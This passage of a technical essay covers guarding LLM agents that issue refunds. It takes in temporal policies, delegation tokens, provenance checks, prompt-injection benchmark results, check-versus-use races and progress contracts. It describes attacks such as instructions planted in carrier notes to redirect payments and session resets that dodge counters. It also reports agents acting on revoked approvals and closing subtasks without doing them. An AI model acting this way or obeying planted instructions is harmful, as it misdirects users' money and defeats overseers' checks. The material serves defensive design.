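AWS released one answer that summer. Dogwood is a language that accepts every Cedar policy and adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), its interpreter turns each temporal condition into a field that it fills from the event history, after which Cedar decides as usual. The history thus moves out of the application and into the policy engine. Adapting a pattern from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the shop could require one approval per refund:

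```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
    !Action::"refund"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.order: context.input.order }
    since within 1h Action::"approve"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.order: context.input.order,
        output.approved: true }
};
```

A refund passes if the policy service approved the same order within the last hour and no refund on that order has completed since. How recent an approval must be is a verification question. To enforce a limit of two transfers, a forbid rule counts the transfer requests so far, including the current one, and blocks the current request if the count exceeds two.

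Such rules can fail when an agent sends several calls at once. InfoQ describes AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers of 2,000 dollars under a cap of 5,000. A rule that sums completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, whereas a rule that sums requests blocks the third. The one-approval rule above appears to have the same gap. It has to check for completed refunds, because the history already includes the current request and a rule that checked for requests would block every refund. Two refunds sent together after one approval would then both pass, unless the payment service refuses the second.

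The count also covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier and can restart the count from zero by starting a new session, so AWS warns against using the pattern as a hard limit on a caller who controls that identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists limits of 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy, and a window of at most 24 hours. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, so an engineer who adds the approval rule can no longer use them to check the whole policy set for conflicts.

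Other languages make different trade-offs:

- *LEANGUARD* (2026) has three operators that look backwards: the condition held at the previous relevant event, held once before, or has held since some event. Its proofs, which a computer has checked, establish that the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the rule.
- *Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences of calls with an extended form of regular expressions. It allows a call only if the sequence so far, with the new call added, is the beginning of a permitted sequence. A policy may also delegate a condition to a language model, and its verdict is then no longer certain to repeat.
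- *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) evaluates each action against the full history of admitted effects, even if the agent has switched to another interface or received a new grant. This addresses the kind of reset that Dogwood's sessions allow.

An authorisation check only needs to look at past events, since everything a permission depends on has happened by the time of the request. Checking a duty to send a confirmation afterwards requires looking at later events, and InfoQ lists rules of that kind as future work for Dogwood.

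### Authority that passes between agents

Suppose the shop splits the helpdesk between two agents. A triage agent reads the emails and has no refund tool. A payments agent has the tool and takes requests from the triage agent. A fraudster's email persuades the triage agent to request a refund, and the payments agent issues it. Each agent has stayed within its capability set, because the triage agent may send messages and the payments agent may issue refunds. But the triage agent has caused a refund that it had no permission to issue itself.

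In the confused deputy problem, an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that authorisation requires more than a valid credential from the calling agent. The check has to cover the chain from the human user through the operator and the agents to the tool, and establish whose authority the call exercises.

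Reviewing each agent's permissions separately will miss such routes. Parisel proposes drawing them as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In either case, the reach of their combined permissions must also meet a threshold set by the security team. Messages create arrows in both directions, since a reply can also carry instructions. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows, so the triage agent's would include refunds. The method deliberately overestimates autonomy, because an arrow marks a possible route that data may never have taken.

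The usual remedy is attenuation, which means that an agent can pass on only a subset of its own authority. The triage agent has no authority over refunds and so has none to pass on. In AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, authority takes the form of a signed token. An agent can derive a token for another agent only under these conditions:

- the action and the resource stay the same;
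- the budget of calls is no larger;
- the expiry time is no later;
- the number of times the recipient may pass the authority on is strictly smaller.

A supervisor whose token covers three refunds in the next 30 seconds could give a worker one refund in the next 20. Because the last number falls at every hop, every chain must end. Before a call runs, AgentCap follows the chain from the worker's token back to the original and checks the signature, the limits and any revocation at each hop. In tests built for this purpose, it rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. However, the list contains no limit on amounts, so a supervisor apparently cannot use it to limit a worker to small refunds.

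Attenuation solves the problem of the two helpdesk agents only if the payments agent acts on authority it received from the triage agent. If the payments agent is allowed to obtain refund tokens itself, a persuasive message from the triage agent can lead it to request one, even though the triage agent passes it no token. AgentCap permits this because an agent that receives a message continues to act under its own capabilities. Whether the fraudster gets paid then depends on the checks that AgentCap applies to the payments agent's request.

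### How AgentCap issues a token

AgentCap gives an agent no standing authority over its tools. For each call, the agent has to obtain a token from a policy engine, and a separate gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. Suppose the payments agent proposes to refund 80 euros on order 4471 and declares the purpose "lost parcel". The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

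1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents after repeated anomalies.
2. The refund tool corresponds to a capability in the policy's catalogue.
3. The protected arguments, here the account that receives the money, have an acceptable origin.
4. The policy lists "lost parcel" as a permitted purpose for refunds.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the threshold for refunds.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, in the same session, for every capability that refunds depend on, such as looking up orders.
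7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading all customer data and sending external email.

If any condition fails, the engine refuses and logs the reason. Otherwise it signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, with an expiry time and a budget of calls. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The gateway then checks that the signature is valid, that the token has not expired or been revoked, that its budget has not run out, and that its agent, action and resource match the call.

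Conditions 4 and 6 establish less than they seem to. The model supplies the purpose in condition 4, so a hijacked model can falsely give "lost parcel" as the purpose. The declaration only ties the token to one purpose that the policy allows. The lookup token required by condition 6 shows that the agent was entitled to look up the order, but not that the carrier reported the parcel lost.

Conditions 6 and 7 can also conflict if a capability requires another that the policy forbids alongside it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program that searches policies for such conflicts before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer.

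The trust score in condition 5 starts at 0.8. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row bring it to 0.27, which is below the sandbox threshold of 0.3. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so if an agent at the starting score requests one payment before the required lookup, its score drops to 0.56 and it needs 79 normal outcomes before it can send money again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that none of the 23 settings they tried blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request. A shop that copied the sample values would probably find them too strict for an agent that makes honest mistakes.

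### Where an argument came from

An agent's credential usually lets it do more than the user intended. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to refund the customer on order 4471, but someone has planted a sentence in the carrier's tracking notes saying that refunds for this parcel go to a certain bank account. The agent looks up the order, obtains approval and sends 80 euros to that account. The tool, amount, purpose and sequence of steps are correct, and only the recipient is wrong.

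Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. They separate two graphs that meet at each tool call. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where the content came from. The first graph doesn't reveal the planted sentence, because the clerk did authorise a refund, but the second traces the account number back to the tracking notes.

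Condition 3 of AgentCap uses this second kind of information. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and certain database fields, and others as untrusted, such as free text that a tool retrieved. AgentCap records the values that each source supplied during the run and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it. It would therefore reject the planted account number but accept one that the clerk typed, even if that number also appeared in the tracking notes.

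Dogwood can express a simpler version. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The rule stops an agent from paying an account it made up, but it accepts any account the lookup returned, so the rule's author has to choose a field that outsiders can't write to.

Checking the provenance of data prevents some improper actions but not all. For example, a customer who falsely reports a parcel as lost wants the refund sent to the account the shop already has on file. That account number comes from the order database, so it passes every check of origin.

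### Tests against prompt injection

AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs, such as emails and calendar entries, and measures how often an agent carries them out. Xiao and colleagues used it to test a provenance contract in ContrAgent. They replayed recorded runs instead of running agents, and checked each proposed call up to the first one that ContrAgent would have blocked. They then counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed, because a recording cannot show what the agent would have done after the block.

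The contract blocks a call with side effects if the call's target came from a tool output, was never named by the user, and is outside the set of legitimate targets for the task. With gpt-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 71.8% of tasks with the contract and 72.6% without it, a difference of one task. Across 22 models combined, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%.

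Xiao and colleagues built the contracts using knowledge of the tasks but not of the attacks. They took the legitimate targets from each task's reference solution and from the benchmark's default environment. A shop has no reference solution for future emails and would have to identify legitimate targets some other way, so its results could well be worse.

They also report a much lower figure of 0.79% for gpt-4o. For that variant, they derived contracts from the recorded attacks, including the attackers' addresses, and then scored the contracts on the same attacks. The result shows how well the contracts fit known attacks but is little evidence of how they would handle new ones. The 11.1% is the relevant result, and it is not the best among the defences they compared. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools let through 6.84% of attacks with the same 71.8% of tasks completed,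 according to AgentDojo's published figures. ContrAgent's advantage over that filter is speed, at 0.16 milliseconds per call compared with roughly 500 for the filter.

Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others targeted the text of its answer. A checker that inspects only tool calls cannot detect either kind. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, as with the false claim paid to the account on file. The contract also compares values as text, so it may miss a value that the model has reworded.

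AgentCap's evaluation used live agents on the same benchmark, with 949 attacked and 97 ordinary tasks. Successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. As with ContrAgent, the policies' authors had the descriptions of the user tasks when they wrote the rules, although they fixed the rules before the test. (The comparison system Progent, whose policies a model generates during the run, completed fewer ordinary tasks with GPT-4o.)

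Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some targeted only the agent's text, as in the ContrAgent replay. Some changed an argument that the policy did not protect, and others passed a protected value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. A better policy could stop the last two kinds, but only once someone notices the missing label.

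## Verification before side effects

An authorised agent can still act on a claim that nobody has checked. Paduraru and colleagues offer a contract template against this: a verifier step must come within the last *h* steps before any external call with side effects. A verifier step is a step whose only job is to check a condition before a side effect, such as a query to the shop's policy service. Let effect(*t*) be true if step *t* has a side effect, and check(*s*) if step *s* is a verifier step. The template then becomes

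∀*t*: effect(*t*) → ∃*s*: *t* − *h* ≤ *s* < *t* ∧ check(*s*).

The early refund on order 4471 fails for every *h*, because no check comes before it.

The value of *h* is a compromise. With *h* = 1, an agent that obtains approval, reads the customer's bank details and then pays has broken the contract, although it did nothing wrong. With *h* = 50, a check made for an earlier ticket can count towards the current one. The window is also counted in steps rather than time, so three steps may take two seconds or, if one waits for a person, two days.

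### Three refunds that pass the template

Suppose the shop sets *h* = 3 and treats each query to the policy service as a verifier step. All three of these traces satisfy the formula:

| Trace | What happens | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The policy service approves 80 euros on order 4471; the agent refunds order 4482 | Nobody checked order 4482 |
| Repeated refund | The policy service approves 80 euros on order 4471; the agent refunds that order three times | The approval was for one refund |
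| Changed order | The policy service approves 80 euros on order 4471; a clerk refunds the customer by phone; the agent refunds order 4471 | The approval was out of date when the agent paid |

The formula would accept a refund that the policy service had just refused, as would the earlier rule that required only a call to the service.

### Binding the check to the refund

The wrong-order trace passes because nothing in the template connects the object of the check to the object of the payment. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, make this connection with a formula that quantifies over calls. One of their examples comes from an airline's helpdesk. With the tool names spelled out and the unused fields left out, it reads

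∀*c*₁: Cancel(*x*). ∃*c*₂: Lookup(*x*′). *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *x* = *x*′.

The formula requires a lookup *c*₂ of reservation *x* before (≺) every call *c*₁ that cancels *x*. The same formula, written for refunds and orders instead of cancellations and reservations, rejects the refund of order 4482. The engineer can also add a condition on the lookup's result. For example, He and colleagues require a check on the same reservation to confirm that the passenger has not flown yet.

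The binding is easy to leave out. He and colleagues wrote 33 such formulas for an online shop. Their rules on orders require a lookup of the same order, but their rule for exchanges, as listed, requires only that the agent has looked up some product, so an agent that looks up a kettle and exchanges a lamp would comply.

An approval that specifies only the order number may also be too broad. An approval for 80 euros on order 4471 should not cover 180 euros on the same order. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore ties an approval to the exact effect: the target, the operation and a digest of the content. The paper collects seventeen security advisories for three agent products in use, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve of them, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution.

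### Using an approval once

Like the simpler approval rule discussed earlier, the lookup formula lets one check cover any number of refunds. It also sets no time limit on the check, and it passes even when the trace contains newer evidence against the action. For example, one of the shop rules allows a cancellation if any earlier lookup showed the order as "pending", even if a more recent lookup showed "delivered".

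A stronger contract can deal with all of this. Let approve(*s*, *o*, *a*) mean that the policy service approves a refund of *a* euros on order *o* at step *s*, and let refund(*t*, *o*, *a*) mean that the agent pays it at step *t*. For all *t*, *o* and *a*:

refund(*t*, *o*, *a*) → ∃*s*: *t* − *h* ≤ *s* < *t* ∧ approve(*s*, *o*, *a*) ∧ ¬∃*u*: *s* < *u* < *t* ∧ (refund(*u*, *o*) ∨ refuse(*u*, *o*)).

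Like the Dogwood rule shown earlier, this requires that the same order was approved and has not been refunded since. It also ties the approval to the amount, and a later refusal cancels the approval. In the repeated trace, the first refund passes and the second fails.

A single ∃*s* covers all these conditions, so one approval must meet them all. Santos-Grueiro shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the policy service issues an approval when the order record is at version 7. The record then moves to version 8, and the service issues an approval for that version but withdraws it. A checker that tests separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval names the current version will find that both are true. But the only live approval is for version 7, so no valid approval covers the refund.

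Two refunds sent at once can still both pass, as with the temporal policies discussed earlier. The payment service can close this gap by accepting each approval only once. It has to use up the approval and make the payment atomically, i.e. as one operation that no other process can interrupt. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes such a design, in which the service uses up a one-time number before it carries out the effect. Its prototype keeps these numbers in memory, and a real payment provider has partial failures of its own to handle. (If the payment times out, the shop also has to find out whether the money left, which is a matter of containment.)

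### The race between check and use

The changed-order trace satisfies even the stronger contract. The clerk's refund is not a step in the agent's run, so no contract on that trace can refer to it. The shop has to repeat the check against the order database at the moment of payment.

In a time-of-check to time-of-use race, an old problem in computer security, a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

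Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, brought the problem to LLM agents, in what *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes as the first dedicated study. They kept the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and labelled them by hand. In 56, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. They then tried three defences:

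- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tools into one call cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These figures count runs in which a race was possible, whether or not it caused a loss. Fusing looks the most useful of the three, but the model can no longer read the result of the check before it acts, so a fused "look up and refund" tool would need the refund condition built in.

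*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents, attributes the wide gap to slow models, which need seconds to interpret a page while it keeps changing. Even *h* = 1 allows for such a delay.

Agents can't be relied on to recheck an approval before acting on it. Santos-Grueiro gave five models eighteen tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The prompt stated the authorisation rule, but when no notice of the change arrived, all five mostly went ahead without valid authority, even where one of their tools would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two. In a separate test with coding agents, owners withdrew permission to publish to production twelve times. A service that checked only whether the code was unchanged published it every time, while one that rechecked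 the permission never did.

### Checking a version number or checking the facts

A commit guard is a check that runs inside the operation that makes a change permanent. It can ask whether anything has changed since the agent looked, or whether the facts that justify the action still hold. For the helpdesk, these are two versions of one database command:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 4471 AND version = 17;

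UPDATE orders SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 4471 AND carrier_status = 'lost'
  AND refunded = false;
```

Either command would stop the agent after the clerk's refund. If the clerk had only added a note to the order, the version number would have changed and the first command would have blocked a refund that was still due.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this difference in a study they revised in September 2026. They defined sixteen operations on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file that nothing uses, or granting a role. For each one they paired changes that make the action unsafe with changes that leave it safe. One operation promotes a data snapshot that has passed validation:

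| Change just before the promotion | Global counter | Record version | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation; its version rises from 17 to 18 | block | block | block |
| An audit field changes; its version rises from 17 to 18 | block | block | allow |
| A note arrives in another table; its version stays at 17 | block | allow | allow |

The global counter covers more than the record, so it also goes up when the note arrives, but it did not cover some tables in the test database. The guard on facts rechecks the conditions for the promotion, for example that the snapshot has passed validation and that nobody has promoted it yet.

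The main test used a real PostgreSQL database, with a second program timed to make its change between the check and the write. Each guard handled 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of them involving a harmless change. A separate checker then examined what the database had stored. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the list of facts did not cover, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota.

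| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Extra hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | not reported |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | not reported |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Record version | 0% | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Facts | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The separate check did no better than no check, because the change always came after it. The record version's false-block rate was 80% because the test was designed so that four out of five harmless changes raised the version. A shop where few people touch an open order would have far fewer false blocks.

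The last column is the main argument for version numbers. A guard on facts protects only against changes that someone anticipated. If a colleague marks order 4471 as suspected fraud, the second command above will still pay, while the first will stop. Every guard missed two of the hazards because the change was in a table that none of them covered. A shop could use both kinds of guard, blocking the payment when a fact no longer holds and asking the agent to read the order again when only the version has changed.

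Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models, each including the record version the model expected. When the guard relied on that number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If it wrote 18 instead of 17 and a harmful change then raised the record to 18, the guard let the action through. The same guard allowed no unsafe writes when the software around the model recorded the version instead.

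Checks that depend on facts in other tables need more care. Zheng and colleagues added a condition to file deletion that no other record refers to the file. This stopped the deletion in all 100 trials where the reference already existed, but in none of the 100 where another program was adding the reference at that moment. Making both programs lock the file's record before checking or changing anything reduced the failures to zero and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The lock works only if every program that can add a reference uses it.

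A related weakness affects the helpdesk because its policy service is a separate system. When authorisation came from an outside service in the test, 9.1% of database writes were unsafe because the service withdrew its permission before the write happened. Santos-Grueiro addresses this with a reservation, a short-lived permit that the approval service issues for one exact effect and the receiving service uses up as it writes.

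The information an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries. In the replays where no retry was safe, agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they saw the current record, to 5.2% when they were also told that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which one.

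Zheng and colleagues wrote both the guards and the checker for the same sixteen operations, so a condition they overlooked could be missing from both. Their figures for safe completion (74.4% with facts, 38.1% with the record version) also include runs in which the other program, not the agent, produced the right final state. But the ranking of the guards on harmless changes should carry over to other systems, because it follows from how the guards work.

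### Checks on commands and file edits

A verifier can also test whether the action makes sense as written. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) builds such verifiers for shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and for edits to program files. It mainly addresses silent failures, where an action takes effect in the wrong place without an error.

The command verifier checks that the command parses, that the program it names exists, and that the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, four fifths of them deliberately broken, it caught 95.8% of the broken ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All 198 wrong rejections came from the options check, because the help text was incomplete or the verifier parsed it incorrectly. The other two checks caught half of the broken commands and rejected no valid ones.

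The verifier abstains, letting the command through, if it can extract no options from the program's help text. Althoubi also made it abstain on options written as a single dash followed by several letters, which are ambiguous. This reduced false rejections to 7.0% and missed no additional errors. However, none of the broken commands contained an error in that type of option, so the test could not show whether the change would let such errors through. For live use, he suggests that the two exact checks block a command and the options check only warn.

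File edits are exposed to the race between check and use, because a file can change after an agent reads it. If someone adds a line near the top before the agent's edit arrives, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines. In tests on 640 edits, a shift of one line made 99.1% of the edits that used line numbers corrupt the file silently. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did so, because they failed with an error if the quotation didn't match. Quoting the old text works like a commit guard on facts, but it covers only the facts in the quotation.

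Exact quotation also rejects many harmless edits, for example when only the indentation has changed. Althoubi therefore wrote a guard that accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best candidate. The guard let through one silent error in 8,320 trials. On perturbed files it applied 51% of single edits correctly, compared with 98% for a looser matcher that sometimes changed the wrong place.

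Neither verifier checks whether the action is a good idea. A valid command can delete the wrong folder, and a well-formed refund can go to a customer who is lying. Most of the errors Althoubi tested were artificial. The 42 commands and 9 edits he took from a real model contained no errors, so it is unclear how many failures such checks would prevent in practice.

### Programs, models and people as verifiers

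The template doesn't say who or what performs the verifier step. Paduraru and colleagues let a person or a designated component give approval, and the component could be a fixed program or a second language model, which fail in different ways.

An engineer can trace why a deterministic test gave its answer, but the test errs when its conditions are incomplete or its data is stale. In the commit-guard study, a predicate that read permissions from an outdated cache allowed actions that were no longer permitted. Such errors are systematic. If a test lacks a fraud condition, it will skip that check for every refund until someone adds it.

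A second model can judge things that are hard to write as a condition, such as whether a customer's story is consistent. As a baseline, He and colleagues had a model read the airline's full policy and judge every proposed call. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of tasks without a violation rose from 65.2% to 74.0%. On the shop's tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both agent and judge, violations fell only from 17 to 16 in 114 tasks, while the share of tasks completed fell from 53.5% to 43.0%. The judge was always the same model as the agent and ran at low reasoning effort where that setting existed, so a different or more careful judge might do better. Instructions hidden in a customer's email could also influence a judge that reads it.

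Human reviewers can use knowledge that isn't in any database, but they are slow, and Althoubi argues that nobody can review every action of a fast agent. Waiting for their answer also lengthens the time between the check and the action. In five of the seventeen advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance after the approved script was rewritten. A human approval therefore needs a deterministic recheck when the action runs. For example, a clerk can decide whether a customer deserves a payment, and the payment service can then confirm that the order, amount and account have not changed since the clerk saw them.

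### When a recheck is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a harmful change occurs between check and write, and *H* the loss if the action then goes ahead. Let *c* be the cost of the recheck, *f* the chance that it blocks a refund that is still due, and *b* the cost of such a block. If the recheck catches every harmful change, it pays for itself when

*p* × *H* > *c* + *f* × *b*.

If one order in a thousand changes in a way that makes an 80-euro refund wrong, the expected loss without a recheck is 8 cents per refund. The computing cost of a recheck is negligible by comparison. Santos-Grueiro measured an average added delay of less than a millisecond on a path that took about 50 milliseconds, and the model has usually taken seconds to make the decision already. A guard on facts that never blocks a valid refund is clearly worth running.

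If a fifth of orders receive some harmless update in the meantime, a version guard stops about 200 good refunds for each bad one. The guard is then worth having only if a false block costs less than 40 cents. That is plausible if the agent just rereads the order, but not if each block goes to a clerk. For an action that destroys data or grants access, *H* is much larger, so even a crude guard is easy to justify.

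The engineering work is often the larger burden. Someone has to list the facts, and the service that carries out the action has to support a conditional write. If the service doesn't support one, the shop may be able to delay the action instead. *REVISE* (2026) keeps tool effects in a staging area until a final check succeeds, and uses the same lock for that check as for incoming changes. This would suit the confirmation email, which the shop can't recall after sending.

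Failing that, an ordinary check immediately before the call helps. When Zheng and colleagues let changes arrive at random times, writes without a check were unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts in the settings they highlight, compared with at most 0.2% when a separate check ran just before the write. The same check failed completely when the change was timed to fall just after it. It may be enough when coworkers happen to edit the same order, but an attacker who can choose when to make the change will get past it.

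## Progress toward termination

An agent that stays within its permissions and checks every refund can still repeat steps without ever finishing. The contract condition "the agent eventually finishes" is a liveness property, so no prefix of a trace can refute it. After ten thousand steps, the agent might still finish at the next one. Adding a bound makes the condition checkable, because "the agent finishes within 50 steps" is false once step 50 passes without termination. Paduraru and colleagues set such a horizon for every run and report the non-termination rate, the share of runs that reach the horizon without a terminal action. Runs that end in a safe abort or an explicit report of failure count as terminated.

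A horizon reveals a lack of progress only when the run reaches it, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that was nearly done from one that had achieved nothing since step 5. A progress contract checks during the run whether the amount of work left is shrinking.

### A potential that has to fall

The potential Φ is a non-negative number, computed from the state, that stands for the work left to do. Paduraru and colleagues give this example:

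Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries.

An engineer can weight the three terms differently. If the software around the model keeps these counts, nobody has to rely on the model's own estimate of its progress.

Let Φ_t be the potential after step *t*, and Φ_0 its value at the start. The contract requires the potential to fall at least once in every window of *w* steps, unless the run ends. So for every *k*, either the run ends by step *k* + *w*, or

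Φ_{t+1} < Φ_t for some *t* with *k* ≤ *t* < *k* + *w*.

(The formula in the paper covers *w* + 1 changes of the potential, although the prose speaks of a window of length *w*. The version above follows the prose.)

This rule catches an agent that keeps rewriting its plan without acting on it, because the potential stays flat. It also catches two agents that hand the same subtask back and forth. It can miss a deadlock. If two agents each wait for the other's approval and neither acts, the trace records no new steps and the window never fills, so the shop also needs a time limit. The rule can also fail an agent that is only waiting. If a clerk takes an hour to approve a refund and the agent asks for news every minute, the agent will fail the contract for any reasonable *w* unless the engineer leaves those waiting steps out of the count.

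### A retry loop that passes

Suppose the helpdesk agent has three subtasks: find out what happened to the parcel, decide on the refund and reply to the customer. The logistics service is down. The agent starts a retry, which raises the potential from 3 to 4. When the retry fails, the agent closes it, which returns the potential to 3, and then starts another.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
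|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest so far | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With *w* = 4, every window contains two falls, so the agent can continue like this forever without breaking the contract. The same is true for any *w* of 2 or more. With *w* = 1, the contract would detect the loop, but it would also fail any agent that needs two steps for one subtask. Paduraru and colleagues would still count this run as non-terminating once it reached the horizon, but the progress contract gives no earlier warning, even though a retry loop is one of the most common ways for an agent to get stuck.

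### Requiring a new minimum

A stronger rule closes this gap. It does not appear in Paduraru and colleagues' framework, and both the rule and the argument for it are worked out here. Let *m*_t be the lowest potential reached up to step *t*. For every *k*, either the run ends by step *k* + *w*, or

*m*_{k+w} < *m*_k.

The potential must reach a new minimum within every window. The retry loop fails at step 4 because the potential has not fallen below its starting value of 3.

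If the potential is a whole number, the rule also limits the length of the run. Take Φ_0 = 5 and *w* = 4. Each new minimum is at least 1 lower than the last, so the lowest value is at most 4 by step 4, 3 by step 8, 2 by step 12, 1 by step 16 and 0 by step 20. The potential can't go below 0, so the next window can't contain a new minimum, and the run must end by step 24. In general, a run that keeps the rule ends by step

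*w* × (Φ_0 + 1).

A potential that isn't restricted to whole numbers can keep falling forever without reaching zero. For example, the sequence 5, 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 and so on reaches a new minimum at every step but never gets to 4. Counts with fixed positive weights avoid this problem because they can take only finitely many values between zero and the starting value. A score such as "estimated share of work remaining" can still fall forever unless the rule also requires a minimum drop.

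Computer scientists use the same idea to prove that programs stop. As *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) explains, a ranking function maps the program's states to a well-founded set and strictly decreases as the program runs. In a well-founded set, such as the whole numbers from 0 up, no sequence of values can decrease forever. For a loop that subtracts 1 from *n* until *n* reaches 0, *n* itself is a ranking function. No method can decide for every program whether it terminates, but finding a ranking function for a particular program proves that it does.

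Under the new-minimum rule, the ranking function consists of the lowest potential so far and the number of steps left before the next minimum is due. Each step either lowers the first number and resets the second, or leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second by 1. For ordinary code, a ranking function is used to prove, before the code runs, that every possible execution terminates. Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will close its next subtask, so the contract can't guarantee that the agent will finish. But a run that isn't getting closer to finishing will break the rule within *w* steps, and the surrounding software can then halt it.

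### Work that the agent discovers

The drawback of the stronger rule is that honest agents sometimes find more to do. In the run below, the agent starts with two subtasks, tracing the parcel and replying to the customer, then learns that the shop sent the order in three parcels. The last column is for a remedy explained below the table.

| Step | What happens | Potential | Lowest so far | Potential plus unused allowance |
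|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent has two subtasks | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | The lookup completes the first subtask | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | The agent adds a subtask for each of the three parcels | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | The agent traces the first parcel | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | The agent traces the second parcel | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | The agent traces the third parcel | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | The agent replies to the customer | 0 | 0 | 2 |

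With *w* = 4, the agent must reach a lower minimum than the one at step 1 by step 5. At step 5 it only matches that minimum, so it fails the contract one step before it completes the job. This run would pass under Paduraru and colleagues' weaker rule.

One remedy is to give the agent an allowance for new work and add the unused part to the potential. With an allowance of 5, the sum starts at 7. When the agent opens three subtasks at step 2, the potential rises by 3 and the allowance falls by 3, so the sum stays the same. Completing a subtask lowers the sum, which reaches a new minimum at every other step in the table, and the run passes. The bound becomes *w* × (Φ_0 + allowance + 1), which is 32 steps here.

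The remedy still catches the retry loop, provided that each retry also reduces the allowance by 1. The sum starts at 8 and falls by 1 with each failed retry, until the allowance runs out at step 10. The sum reaches no new minimum in the next four steps, so the run fails at step 14, after five retries that the contract permitted. The difficulty is choosing the allowance. A shop can probably tell from old tickets how many extra subtasks a refund tends to need, but there is no obvious limit for an agent researching an open question.

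### Subtasks closed without being done

Both rules depend on an accurate count. If the model keeps its own to-do list, it can tick off "find out what happened to the parcel" without looking anything up. The potential then falls from 3 to 0 in three steps, and the progress contract passes an agent that has done nothing. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model that mistakenly records the parcel as checked will produce the same trace.

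The remedy is a second trace contract, under which a subtask may close only if the trace contains evidence that somebody did it. Let close(*t*, *q*) mean that subtask *q* closes at step *t*, and let done(*s*, *q*) mean that step *s* returned a result that completes *q*. For all *t* and *q*:

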